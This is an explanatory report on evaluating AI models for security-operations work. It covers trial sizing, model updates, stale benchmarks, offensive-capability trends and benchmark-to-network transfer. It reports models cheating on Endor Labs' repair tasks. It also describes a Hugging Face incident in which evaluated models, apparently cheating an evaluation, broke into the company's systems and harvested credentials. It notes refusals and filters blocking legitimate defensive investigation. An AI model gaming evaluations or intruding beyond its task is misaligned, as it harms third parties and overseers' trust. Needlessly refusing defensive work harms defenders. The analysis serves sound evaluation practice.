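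cases per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power, so the trial will detect a real saving of this size four times out of five. The result is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (50 / 20)² = 98, or about 100 cases per group. A 10% saving would need about 400 per group.

Times for real tickets can vary much more. In the university SOC, half the tickets took between 7.3 and 27.9 minutes, and a few stayed open for days. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, as they roughly do for many such tasks, detecting a 20% reduction in time would require about 310 tickets per group. A timer that analysts can pause would reduce this number, because some of the variation comes from interruptions.

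These calculations assume independent cases, so 100 alerts handled by two analysts would not be enough. The firm could randomly decide for each incoming alert whether the analyst may use the assistant. Every analyst would then work both with and without it throughout the trial, and changes in experience or in the mix of alerts would affect both groups of alerts about equally.

Measuring a change in missed attacks takes far more cases than measuring a change in the time analysts spend, because attacks are rare. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%, a trial needs about 290 attacks per group. If 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample, that means about 2,400 emails per group. A trial with 100 emails per group would include only about 12 attacks in each, so finding no significant increase in missed attacks would be very weak evidence that there was none. Planting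 extra attacks reduces the number of emails needed, but analysts may become more suspicious if they notice how many attacks there are.

### When the provider updates the model

A trial with 200 tickets would have taken five to six months at the university SOC's pace. OpenAI released three major models between July and November 2026, so a hosted product could easily be updated during a trial of that length.

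The model probably changed during the eSentire study. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) says gpt-4-0613 was introduced in June 2023, but the query log begins on 18 May, so the earliest queries must have gone to a different model. According to Tech.co (2023), applications that used the plain name "gpt-4" were due to switch automatically on 27 June. If eSentire's application switched then, fewer than 400 of the 3,090 queries came before the change. A change of model hardly matters for a study of what analysts ask, but it could distort a study of how well the model answers.

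Suppose the invented firm runs a twelve-week trial with 100 alerts per group, and the vendor replaces the model after week six. The assistant saves 25% of analysts' time before the update and 5% after it, so the overall figure of 15% is too low for the old version and too high for the new one.

The firm could avoid this problem by freezing the version. That is easiest with an open-weight model on its own machine, though it must also freeze the prompt and tools, which Banstola and colleagues chose not to do. With a hosted model, it can request a dated snapshot, but the provider may withdraw it. OpenAI planned to retire gpt-4-0314 on 13 September 2023, which would have cut short a ten-month trial started in May. It extended support to at least June 2024 after customers objected. Some finished products don't let customers choose a snapshot.

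If freezing is impossible, the firm can split the analysis at the update. This works only if it knows the date of the update and kept a control group throughout, because otherwise the split is a before-and-after comparison. Splitting also makes the estimates less precise. Each half of the trial has 50 alerts per group, enough to reliably detect a saving of 28% but not one of 20%. The drop of 20 points between the halves has a 95% interval from −8 to 48, so the firm couldn't be sure that the update made any difference. To detect a drop of that size reliably, it would need about 400 alerts per group over the whole trial.

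The third choice is to declare that the trial tests the product, including any updates that arrive. The 15% is then a fair estimate of the average saving over those twelve weeks, and a customer who can't control updates may find it more relevant than a result for a frozen snapshot. The report should give the dates and every known change, and not credit the result to a named model. The firm should choose this option before the trial starts, because after the update it may be tempted to report whichever version of the result looks best.

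## What a result says about later model versions

How useful a result is for judging a later version of the model depends on what readers want to conclude from it.

### Four claims with different lifespans

Suppose people at the invented firm read in October that snapshot X-2026-09-14 answered 80 of 100 questions about phishing intrusions and that a rival model, Y, answered 74. In a separate hunt, neither model found the malicious program on the engineer's laptop. They might draw any of four conclusions.

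| Claim | What a new version does to it |
|---|---|
| "This snapshot answered 80 of the 100 questions under these conditions" | Nothing. Only an error in the test could overturn it |
| "Models can't find an intruder without an alert" | The first success by any model in any harness refutes it |
| "X is better than Y at this work" | It may reverse when either model changes |
| "This setup is safe to run on our alerts" | It lapses until somebody tests the new setup |

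The second claim is the most fragile, because a tester can only show that a few models failed in a few harnesses. Chona and colleagues concluded that current models were poorly suited to threat hunting after testing Claude Opus 4.6 and four others. Anyone who repeats that conclusion about "current models" a year later is making a claim about models the team never tested.

Model rankings can change from one task to another, even before a new version arrives. Anand and colleagues found that no model did best on every investigation task, and that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. A firm that reads that one model beats another should at least check that the comparison used the task it cares about.

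The claim about safety depends on which mistakes the model makes as well as on its average score. Suppose the firm lets the agent close alerts about foreign sign-ins because X never wrongly closed one during testing. The next version could score 85% overall and still wrongly close some of those alerts.

### Is a score a lower bound?

Many testers treat a score as a minimum because they usually use a simple harness and a limited budget, and somebody with more time and money could do better with the same snapshot. AISI described its December results on hacking as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

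For a single snapshot this is usually right, provided that nothing in the test, such as leaked answers or cheating, inflated the score. In a test of software repair by the security company Endor Labs, reviewers confirmed 40 cases of cheating by one model. A score that includes such successes may overstate what the model can do without cheating.

Readers who apply the minimum to the next version are assuming that it is at least as good at the task as the tested version, and that it will do the task when asked.

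A later model may refuse more requests. On OpenAI's own test of attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model is supposed to refuse these requests, so the higher rate alone doesn't show that it also refuses more defensive work. But a request to analyse malware can look much like a request to write it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. A firm without a provider's approval for security work could get less work out of a model after upgrading to a more capable one.

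A score for a new model version may be based partly on an older model's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Versions also differ in how they use their tools. On BOTS v1, Fable 5 made about half as many tool calls as Opus 4.8 and scored 5.5 points lower. Kassianik and colleagues did not establish that making fewer calls caused the lower score, and the gap could be due to chance. Still, a firm that had tuned its harness for a model that makes many tool calls would have reason to test again with a version that makes fewer.

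A reader can reasonably assume that the tested snapshot can perform at least as well as it did in the test, but that assumption is a poor guide to what a customer will get from the model's successor.

### Successive versions on the same defensive test

The best evidence on how much defensive scores change between model versions comes from researchers who gave several versions the same tasks. Most of the large changes are increases, but some scores level off or fall.

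*AVDA* (2026) tested models on writing detection rules, which turn suspicious log entries into alerts. It scored the rules by similarity (higher is better) and plotted each model's best configuration against its release date. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, from 2024, scored below 0.35. A version of o3 from April 2025 scored 0.49, and GPT-5 scored 0.578 that August. GPT-5.1 came out three months later and scored 0.575. The 0.003 difference is best treated as no change, and *AVDA* cites OpenAI's explanation that it prioritised speed and cost over raw capability in GPT-5.1. Release date correlated strongly with score (0.75), but a prediction based on that trend would have wrongly put GPT-5.1 above GPT-5.

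Jajodia and colleagues added more recently published cases from training websites to their incident-analysis benchmark. GPT-4o answered 36.7% of the questions in seven cases from after April 2024. On four cases from after September 2024, GPT-5 answered nearly every question, including all five about an internet-telephone system and all six about malware traffic. Four cases is a small sample, but the improvement over GPT-4o is large and fits the results on the main benchmark.

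Security advice has changed much less. *HelpBench* (2026) scored models' answers to ordinary people's questions about privacy, safety and security. Within most model families, a newer version scored between 3% lower (Grok 4.20 against Grok 4) and 2% higher (GLM 5.1 against GLM 4.6). The exception was Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored 16% higher than Qwen 3. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had the best score, at 87%. The changes may partly be small because good models had little left to gain, though even GPT-5 scored below 65% on 156 of 2,250 responses. Giving sound advice is also a different skill from investigating an intrusion, so these small changes are weak evidence of how log analysis changes between versions.

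The steepest recent rise in scores is on Endor Labs' leaderboard for repairing real vulnerabilities. Compagna (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, the day after its release, and found that 59.8% of its patches worked but only 19.0% also fixed the vulnerability. The model ranked in the middle of the leaderboard. Endor Labs later reported that second rate as 19.6% for Fable 5, 32.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 37.4% for Fable 5.1.

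Compagna describes 200 tasks, but the percentages fit 179 scored tasks, with 35 secure fixes for Fable 5.0, 58 for Opus 5 and 67 for Fable 5.1. The increase from 35 to 67 is far too large to be luck, but Fable 5.1's nine-task lead over Opus 5 could be. If those two models had different results on 35 tasks, with Fable 5.1 succeeding on 22 and Opus 5 on the other 13, the paired test from the summer re-run example would give p ≈ 0.18.

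The large jump may overstate the improvement in skill. Fable 5.0 had a record number of timeouts and Fable 5.1 had none, so some of the gain could come from finishing more tasks in time. If Fable 5.0 also passed some of the repair tasks to Opus 4.8, as it did in other testers' runs, its 19.6% is partly another model's score. These distinctions matter a great deal to anyone fitting a trend to the scores, but hardly at all to a firm choosing a product, since a timeout leaves the vulnerability unpatched just as a failed repair does.

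A trend across model versions can depend on the day of the test. On BOTS v1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored ten points higher than GPT-5.5 in its first July run and two points lower in its second, after account verification. Scores on a public test like this one can also rise because newer models were trained on the answers.

### How quickly old questions go stale

A model that never changes can also become less accurate, because the work changes. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, October 2026) measured how well a model's scores on older material predict its scores on newer material.

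1. They collected 12 datasets in which every item has a date, including patents, court decisions, medical papers and records of software vulnerabilities.
2. They ran 19 open-weight models on them. Thirteen were ordinary models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Llama families, and six were Qwen models with their reasoning mode switched on.
3. They grouped each model's scores by the year and month of the items.
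4. For each period, they predicted the model's score from earlier periods only, then compared the prediction with the actual score.

The simplest prediction is the average of all earlier periods, as in a benchmark that pools old and new questions into one number. A second method uses only the latest period. The team also tried several forecasting programs, of which Chronos-2 did best.

| Prediction based on | Average error, yearly | Average error, monthly |
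|---|---|---|
| All earlier periods, averaged | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| The latest period only | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

Using only the latest year cut the error by about a third, but that is only one percentage point, too small a change to matter for most purposes. The best and worst of ten identical runs in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues differed by more than that.

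But some of the mistakes were large, which the averages don't show. In one dataset, models had to sort scientific papers by subject. Choosing by the pooled average meant picking Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 years for which the team made predictions, although Qwen3 32B with reasoning was best in ten of them. Llama had done better on the older papers, which continued to dominate the average. Across all the datasets, the forecasting methods roughly halved the share of yearly choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

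The effect was also much larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time. There the pooled average was wrong by 15.5 points and the latest month by 8.5. The latest month still reduced the error by 39% when Thomas and colleagues used only problems from after each model's training cutoff. They did this because the models may have trained on the older problems, which would make old scores too high.

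When choosing between models month by month, the team picked the best one less often using the latest month alone than using the pooled average. Months differ in difficulty, and a hard month lowers every model's score, so accounting for difficulty improves forecasts of the score but not the choice of model.

The study covers little security work. Two of its 12 datasets concern security, and both use short descriptions of vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database. The model names the type of flaw in the first dataset and rates the severity in the second. Neither task involves searching logs or making a series of decisions. The yearly comparison also required five years of history, which leaves four years of predictions for the first dataset and two for the second.

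One result shows that vulnerability records change enough over time to affect a model's accuracy. Thomas and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to name the type of flaw in a record, some on examples from the latest year and others on the same number of examples from all earlier years. The copies trained on the latest year were 2.6 points more accurate on the following year's records. The difference could reflect new kinds of flaws or changes in how people write the descriptions and assign the labels.

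The study compares one model's results on material of different ages. Its main limit for a reader of old benchmarks is that it does not compare a model with its successor. If the invented firm freezes an open-weight agent, the study is a reason to keep adding recent incidents to the firm's tests, but the firm cannot use it to predict how the agent's next version will do.

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models predicted the wording of new texts. Performance stayed stable on new Wikipedia articles but got worse on new BBC stories. The content of the texts helps explain the difference. In a sample, GPT-4o classified about 98% of the Wikipedia items as historical and 92% of the BBC items as concerning recent events. Newly published text can therefore cover old material. Likewise, a log recorded last week may contain a five-year-old ransomware technique,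 so a tester who wants fresh incidents should check the attacker's methods as well as the timestamp.

### How fast attack skills have grown

The figures in this part all come from offensive tasks, such as breaking into a machine or exploiting a flaw, because nobody has published a comparably long, steady series of results for defence.

AISI defines the length of each of its hacking tasks as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. This was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

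In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months three months earlier. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had far exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years become saturated "in months".

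The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly stable when any single model is left out, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is less reliable at the long end, where it depends entirely on those six tasks and few human timings.

A model can change a lot while keeping the same name. AISI first tested one checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) of Mythos Preview, then received a newer one. The newer checkpoint completed a simulated network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. An earlier report that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower would have become outdated even though no new product had been released.

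AISI's latest comparison of versions used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The agent had to obtain the stored password hash of an administrator account. AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The results came out in December:

| Model | Released | Solved | Median time and cost per solution |
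|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | No runs | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives the times and costs. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

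The success rate rose from zero to 100% between two models eight weeks apart. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, it stayed at 100%, but the median time fell by 64% and the cost by 61%. A tester who records only passes and failures will miss this kind of progress.

Testing the older model on the same network makes the comparison much stronger than one based on scores from different tests, but the test had flaws. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block, so the network was easier to attack than intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack.

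Open-weight models trail closed models by some months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on narrow tasks and almost seven months earlier on a simulated network. AISI cautions against applying the gap to other skills. If the gap is similar for defence, even for a firm that insists on running its own model, a result showing that open models can't do a task would go out of date within months of the same result for closed models.

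### Extrapolating nine months ahead

Suppose a firm wants to update a result from nine months ago. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows over nine months by a factor of

2^(9 / 4.7) ≈ 3.8

If a model can complete 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability, its successor would complete one-hour tasks with the same reliability. Using the earlier doubling time of eight months, task length would grow by a factor of 2.2, to only 35 minutes. AISI stresses that its curve is not a prediction, and the next two models after the February estimate didn't follow it.

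There is no valid way to apply the 3.8 figure to a defensive benchmark. Multiplying a score of 80% by 3.8 gives 304%, an impossible score. Dividing the error rate by 3.8 would raise 80% to about 95%, which looks plausible but is no better justified.

The effect on a score depends on how long the test's tasks are. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task takes twice as long. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the old model has on 16-minute tasks and the new one has on hour-long tasks.

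| Every task in the test takes a human | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 93% | 98% | 5 points |
| 1 hour | 52% | 80% | 28 points |
| 20 hours | 5% | 17% | 12 points |

The same progress produces a gain of 5, 12 or 28 points. To tell which gain to expect, the firm would need to know how long each task in the defensive test takes a human and how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and few defensive benchmarks report either.

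Even with those numbers, the calculation would be valid only if defenders' tasks get harder for a model in the same way as attackers' tasks as they get longer. Many of the failures in the defensive tests had little to do with length, such as the false alarms over suspicious-looking names in AuditBench and GPT-5 stopping early in the Cyber Defense Benchmark. A model that can work for twice as long might still make the same mistakes.

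The detection-rule results in *AVDA* allow a rough check of whether the offensive trend predicts defensive skill. At the AISI rate, task length would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 in the three months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, yet the detection score stayed flat. One pair of models can't disprove a general link between offensive and defensive skill, but it shows that a forecast based on the offensive trend can be wrong even for the next model version.

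The trend does justify doubting old negative results. If an agent failed a defensive task nine months ago because the investigation was too long for it, there is a fair chance that a current one would succeed, but the firm would have to run the test to find out.

### When to test again

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, has shown how a tester can handle results that go out of date. In *The Offensive Frontier*, released on 2 September 2026, it ranked 18 models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its Cyber Weapon Index averages two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled software and one for how far the model gets through an intrusion. Claude Mythos came first and was the only model to complete the intrusion.

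Booz Allen then tested newer models and added an addendum whose rankings supersede the original ones, leaving the first report unchanged in the same document. The web page for Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) lists an update dated 9 September, one week after the launch. By 28 October the index covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place and four new entries in the top ten. The page keeps the earlier rankings available. It also marks models that refused to attack, which helps readers tell a refusal from a lack of skill.

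An attack harness, like a new model, could change Booz Allen's ranking. The model in 15th place drew level with the leader when Booz Allen gave it a harness, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. A rule for retesting therefore has to cover harnesses as well as new models.

For the invented firm, any of these events should trigger a new test:

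- The provider releases a new snapshot, moves an alias or announces that it will retire the current version.
- The firm changes the harness, the prompt, the tools, the reasoning setting or the budget.
- The account gets a different access tier, or the agent starts refusing ordinary cases.
- The firm adds a major source of logs, or an analyst catches the agent in a kind of mistake that it did not make before.

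Some changes go unannounced, so the result also needs an expiry date. Given how quickly new versions have appeared in 2026, six months is a reasonable limit for a finding of "safe to run on our alerts", and three months for "models can't do this". These periods are judgements, and a firm with more at stake should shorten them. After Zero Energy, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

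The test can be small. The firm might keep 60 tasks: 30 that the current version solves reliably, 15 that it has never solved, and 15 harmless incidents that it should leave alone. The first group reveals regressions, the second new abilities, and the third whether the new version raises more false alarms. Harmless cases are easy to leave out. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings by asking each whether the same set of logs was real or synthetic. The logs were synthetic, so a model that called everything synthetic would have scored highest, and a second set of real logs would be needed to detect it.

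A program should mark as many of the tasks as possible, because paying people to mark them costs far more than running the model. In one of Endor Labs' runs, $672 of computing produced 156 working patches, of which 67 were secure. Endor Labs estimates that paying an engineer $100 an hour to review all 156, at half an hour each, would cost about $7,800. A firm that has to pay that much for each new version will soon stop testing.

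Sixty tasks can reveal a serious fault but can't show that a version is safe. If the new version solves all 30 tasks in the first group, its true failure rate on tasks like these could still be almost 10%. The set also becomes less useful as models learn to solve everything in it, so the firm should add a few recent incidents each time and test both versions on them.

The firm has to retest the old version alongside the new one. Suppose it picked its 30 "reliable" tasks because the old version solved each of them on a single try, though its chance of solving each was only 80%. An equally good new version will solve about 24, and the firm will see a fall from 100% to 80%. If the firm reran the old version, it would also solve about 24, showing that nothing had changed. Choosing tasks that the old version solved five times out of five makes the false drop smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

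The re-run is possible only while the provider still offers the old version, so the firm should schedule it as soon as it hears of a replacement. If the old version is already gone, the firm can still use an open-weight model as a fixed reference for the tasks and the harness, but it can no longer compare the new version directly with the old one.

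## What a result says about other tasks and real networks

A firm that relies on a published test result assumes that a model's performance on the tested tasks carries over to other defensive tasks, and that its performance in the test environment carries over to the firm's own network. Either assumption can be wrong on its own. A model may investigate phishing well but repair software badly, or do both well in the test environment and then misread the firm's logs.

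### The same models on attack, investigation and repair

Testing whether skill carries over between tasks requires giving the same models several kinds of task. Cisco Foundation AI, a research group at the American networking company, publicly released a benchmark that does this on 2 December 2026. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) describes 1,294 tasks in 18 categories and gives results for 28 models. *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026) lists the best score on each track. A Taiwanese report, *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (商傳媒, 2026), dates the results to 10 November.

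| Track | Tasks | What counts as success | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking contests | 850 challenges from 2023 to 2026 | The exact hidden code | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Exploitation | 229 live vulnerable systems | The hidden code or a completed objective | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigation | 37 incident scenarios with 325 questions | A match with the answer key | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
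| Repair | 178 published flaws in open-source projects | A language model's verdict on the patch | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

In the investigation track, agents search records from Windows and from Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and machines. They reconstruct an attacker's steps and analyse phishing campaigns, but only to answer set questions, as in ExCyTIn-Bench.

Cisco used a simple agent with shell and file tools for every task except repair, where it used a coding agent called mini-SWE-agent. A model's repair and investigation scores therefore come from different agents as well as different tasks. A grading model compares each patch with the published security advisory. Where it can, Cisco also reports whether a known exploit still works and whether the patch passes the project's hidden tests. A firm choosing a repair tool should look at the exploit and test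 results first.

Opus 5.5's score of 76.6% is 249 of the 325 questions. If questions about the same incident have a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, and Fable 5.1's score on 178 repairs has a similar margin. Two equally good models could therefore easily rank in a different order on investigation and repair, so the different leaders are weak evidence that these are separate skills.

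An average over all 1,294 tasks would be nearly useless to a defender, since hacking contests make up 66% of the tasks and incident scenarios 3%. Similarly, an average over all of *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) would measure little more than knowledge, because it combines ten cyber ranges with more than 10,000 knowledge questions.

The bigger difficulty with Sec-ACE is that ten of the 28 models have no offensive results, in eight cases because the provider refused offensive tasks or does not serve them. Those ten models hold seven of the eight best defence scores, so the leaderboard can't show how most of the top defensive models would do on offensive tasks. GPT-6 Cyber leads the offensive tracks among the 18 models with offensive results, and it would still rank first there even if several of the missing models were better at both attack and defence.

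商傳媒 reports that models that refuse to attack often do best at defence. This may be because the strongest general models also have the strictest safeguards, so the pattern does not show that refusing helps.

A smaller comparison suggests that rankings can change a lot between attack and defence. It covers four models that Kassianik and colleagues ran with the same budget on both kinds of task, and that refused few or none of the offensive challenges. On Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 came first, followed by DeepSeek v4 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.8. On the log investigations of BOTS v1, Opus 4.8 came first, followed by Luna, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash. A firm that chose among the four for log analysis by Cybench score would have picked GPT-5.5, which did worse on BOTS v1 than Opus 4.8. With four models, the change in order could be chance, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5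 could answer many of the BOTS v1 questions without the logs.

### Why 64.3% and 3.8% do not form a trend

According to Antipov, the best score on Sec-ACE's questions about threat hunting in Windows telemetry was 64.3%. In the earlier Cyber Defense Benchmark, which also tested threat hunting in Windows logs, the best model found 3.8% of the malicious events. On a chart, the two results would look like a seventeenfold improvement within a year.

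The share of malicious log records an agent flags and the share of questions it answers correctly measure different things, so one run could score low on the first and much higher on the second. Suppose an intrusion leaves 2,500 malicious records and the tester has written ten questions about it. An agent that flags 95 of the records has a recall of 3.8%. If those 95 include the first sign-in, the malicious program and the server the attacker reached, the same agent might answer six or seven of the questions correctly.

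The questions also help the agent, because it learns from each one that there is something to find. The models, harnesses and attacks differed too.

A tester could start a real trend with one extra run, either by giving the Sec-ACE questions to Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the earlier benchmark, or by giving Opus 5.5 the same 26 hunts with the same 50 queries.

### The wrong skill or the wrong place

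A result can fail to carry over because the test lacked construct validity, meaning it did not measure the skill readers care about, or because it lacked external validity, meaning it measured that skill under conditions that differ from those elsewhere. The two problems have different remedies. Suppose an agent scored 80% on questions about phishing and then missed the phishing attack on the invented firm's clerk. If it missed the attack because nobody asked it a question, the firm needs a test without questions. If somebody did ask, and the agent failed because the firm's mail logs use unfamiliar column names, the firm needs the same kind of test on its own logs.

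Testers can check construct validity with data. Two tests of the same skill should rank models in roughly the same order, and scores on a test of log investigation should fall sharply when the models have no tools. Anyone can run both checks on Sec-ACE, because Cisco has published the tasks and the code.

### What is different in a real network

Security products that watch the same activity can report very different things. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute let models attack a staging copy of its research platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. A defensive agent that starts from alerts would have had something to investigate only with the more advanced system, however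 well the agent scored on a benchmark.

Real logs also have gaps. Testers normally make sure that the data contains the answer to each question, so an agent loses no marks by always giving an answer. In the invented firm, some older machines send no logs, so it may be impossible to tell whether the attacker reached them. A tester can delete one log source and see whether the agent reports the gap or makes up an answer.

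Attacks are also much rarer in a firm than in most tests, which lowers precision, the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks. An agent that correctly judges 90% of attacks and 90% of harmless events has a precision of 90% when half the alerts are attacks, but only about 4% when 50 in 10,000 are.

Local knowledge is harder to put into a test. When AISI used a model to review its own source code, the model produced more "high" and "critical" reports than any other method in the exercise. An engineer who knew the code found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or that nobody could exploit them. Some were deliberate compromises, and some were problems that other parts of the system already prevented. The review was the easiest method to set up, but checking its results took more staff time than any other method needed.

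The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar experience on a larger scale. Over a month, teams from nine British government organisations used models to scan their public code and reported 407 findings. Model usage cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding the cost of having people check them. Some were problems the organisations already knew about and had contained by other means. The centre concludes that careful triage matters more than the number of findings.

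An agent in a test can usually do whatever its tools allow, whereas in a firm somebody has to decide what it may do. *PocketAgents* (2026) calls it unsafe to let a model operate enforcement tools directly, or to turn its free-form text into network changes. Its own agents submit structured reports, and a file for each agent limits what those reports can request. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants defensive agents to make significant changes in real time, but with the authorisation of each system's owner. If the invented firm's production manager takes two hours to approve disconnecting the file server, a test in which the agent disconnected it in two minutes is weak evidence of how far the attacker would get.

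A benchmark also tends to give every mistake the same weight. Suppose one agent wrongly locks ten office accounts, costing $50 each, and another makes a single mistake that stops a production line and costs $40,000. The second agent has the lower error rate, even though its mistake cost far more. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout argues that a wrong defensive action in a hospital or industrial plant can do as much harm as the attack.

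### Zero Energy and the missing response team

Zero Energy, the simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, tests attackers, but defenders also want to know what the results mean for their own networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. The test also differs from conditions in a typical company in other ways, most of them listed by Help Net Security, and not all of these differences favour the attacker.

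| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| No security team and no incident response | Helps: nobody disconnects machines or resets passwords |
| A configuration mistake gave access to internal services | Helps: the attacker skips part of the break-in |
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off | Helps, compared with a company that uses it |
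| No real users | Hurts: there is nobody to trick with a phishing email |
| Few old or forgotten systems | Hurts: these are often the easiest way in |
| No internet access, as Mathur reports | Hurts: the agent can't look up published attacks |
| No cloud services for managing identities | Unclear: they add defences and also ways in |

The lack of a response team probably matters most. In some of the live exercises by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a defender stopped the attacker completely. Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection but had no team to follow up. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, so a team that noticed it in the first few hours would have had time to act. AISI could test whether a team would notice by giving analysts the logs of successful runs, mixed with ordinary activity, and timing how long they take to raise the alarm.

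Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, draws a similar limit in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He does not think the results prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or are evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. These views are compatible because many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy.

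### A real investigation that hosted models blocked

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a real intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later identified the intruders as its own models, which were trying to cheat in an evaluation.

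Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to pick out real threats from its telemetry, detected the intrusion. The investigators then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting them from an attacker.

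The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials inside the company. It used the model to reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators of compromise, work out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but gives no measured comparison.

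A firm that had looked only at defensive benchmarks would probably not have expected the block. The GPT-5.6 and Claude models rarely refused on BOTS v1, but that benchmark asks about a well-known training exercise, while Hugging Face was submitting large volumes of live attack material.

The case does not show that GLM-5.2 investigates better than the hosted models, because the hosted models never got to do the work. An account with special approval might have got further with them. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable security models to programmes that require such approval.

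Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. A cheaper precaution is for a firm to take the attack commands from an old incident, remove any passwords and customer data, and send them to its chosen hosted model through the account it would use in an emergency. If the provider blocks them, the firm finds out before it needs the model.

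### From a score to a decision, step by step

Exam designers judge whether a score supports a decision by writing out the argument as a chain of claims, each going a little further than the last, and asking for separate evidence at every step. Suppose a manager at the invented firm argues, "Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.6% on Sec-ACE's incident questions, so we can let it handle our alerts."

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence for Opus 5.5 |
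|---|---|---|
| It answered 76.6% of these questions | Saved runs, a checked answer key, a count of refusals | Good, since outsiders can repeat the test |
| It would do about as well on new questions of the same kind | Many separate incidents, and a no-tools control | Partial, with 37 incidents and a margin of about 6 points |
| It can investigate without set questions | Open-ended tests of the same snapshot | None from Sec-ACE's questions |
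| It can do so in this firm's network | Past cases and a staged intrusion in the firm's own logs | None until the firm tests it |
| The firm can let it handle alerts | The rate and cost of each kind of mistake, and a trial with the firm's analysts | None until the firm tests it |

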